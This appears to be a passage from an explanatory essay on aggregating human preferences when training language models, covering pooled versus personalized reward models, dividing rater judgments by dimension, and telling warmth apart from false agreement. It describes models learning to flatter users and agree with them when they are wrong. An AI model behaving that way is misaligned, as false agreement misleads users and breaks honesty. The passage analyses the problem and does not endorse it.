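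The jailbreak tests show how much fulfilling a request can conflict with avoiding harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, even though the problem in the Pell Grant example came from ignoring a minority's strong preferences.

Pooling preferences across users creates its own problems. If one user likes formal answers and another likes casual ones, a pooled model scores the two styles about equally. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that this satisfies neither user. If one group is larger, the pooled model applies that group's taste to everyone. Pooling would also preserve a widespread liking for flattery, so every user would get flattering answers.

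Coyne recommends dividing what raters judge into dimensions and choosing the right role for raters in each. A developer could then let users decide how long or formal an answer should be, ask experts whether it is true, and set the same limits for everyone on help with dangerous tasks. Preschoolers make a similar distinction when they expect a new person to share someone else's label for a thing more often than that person's preference.

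Flattery is hard to classify as shared value or individual taste because it often combines warmth, which is a matter of taste, with false agreement, which is not. A user who keeps choosing warm, agreeable answers might like either quality. A developer could find out by offering her a choice between a warm answer that corrects her and a cool one that agrees with her. If she picks the correction, the system can learn to be warm without learning to agree with her when she is wrong.
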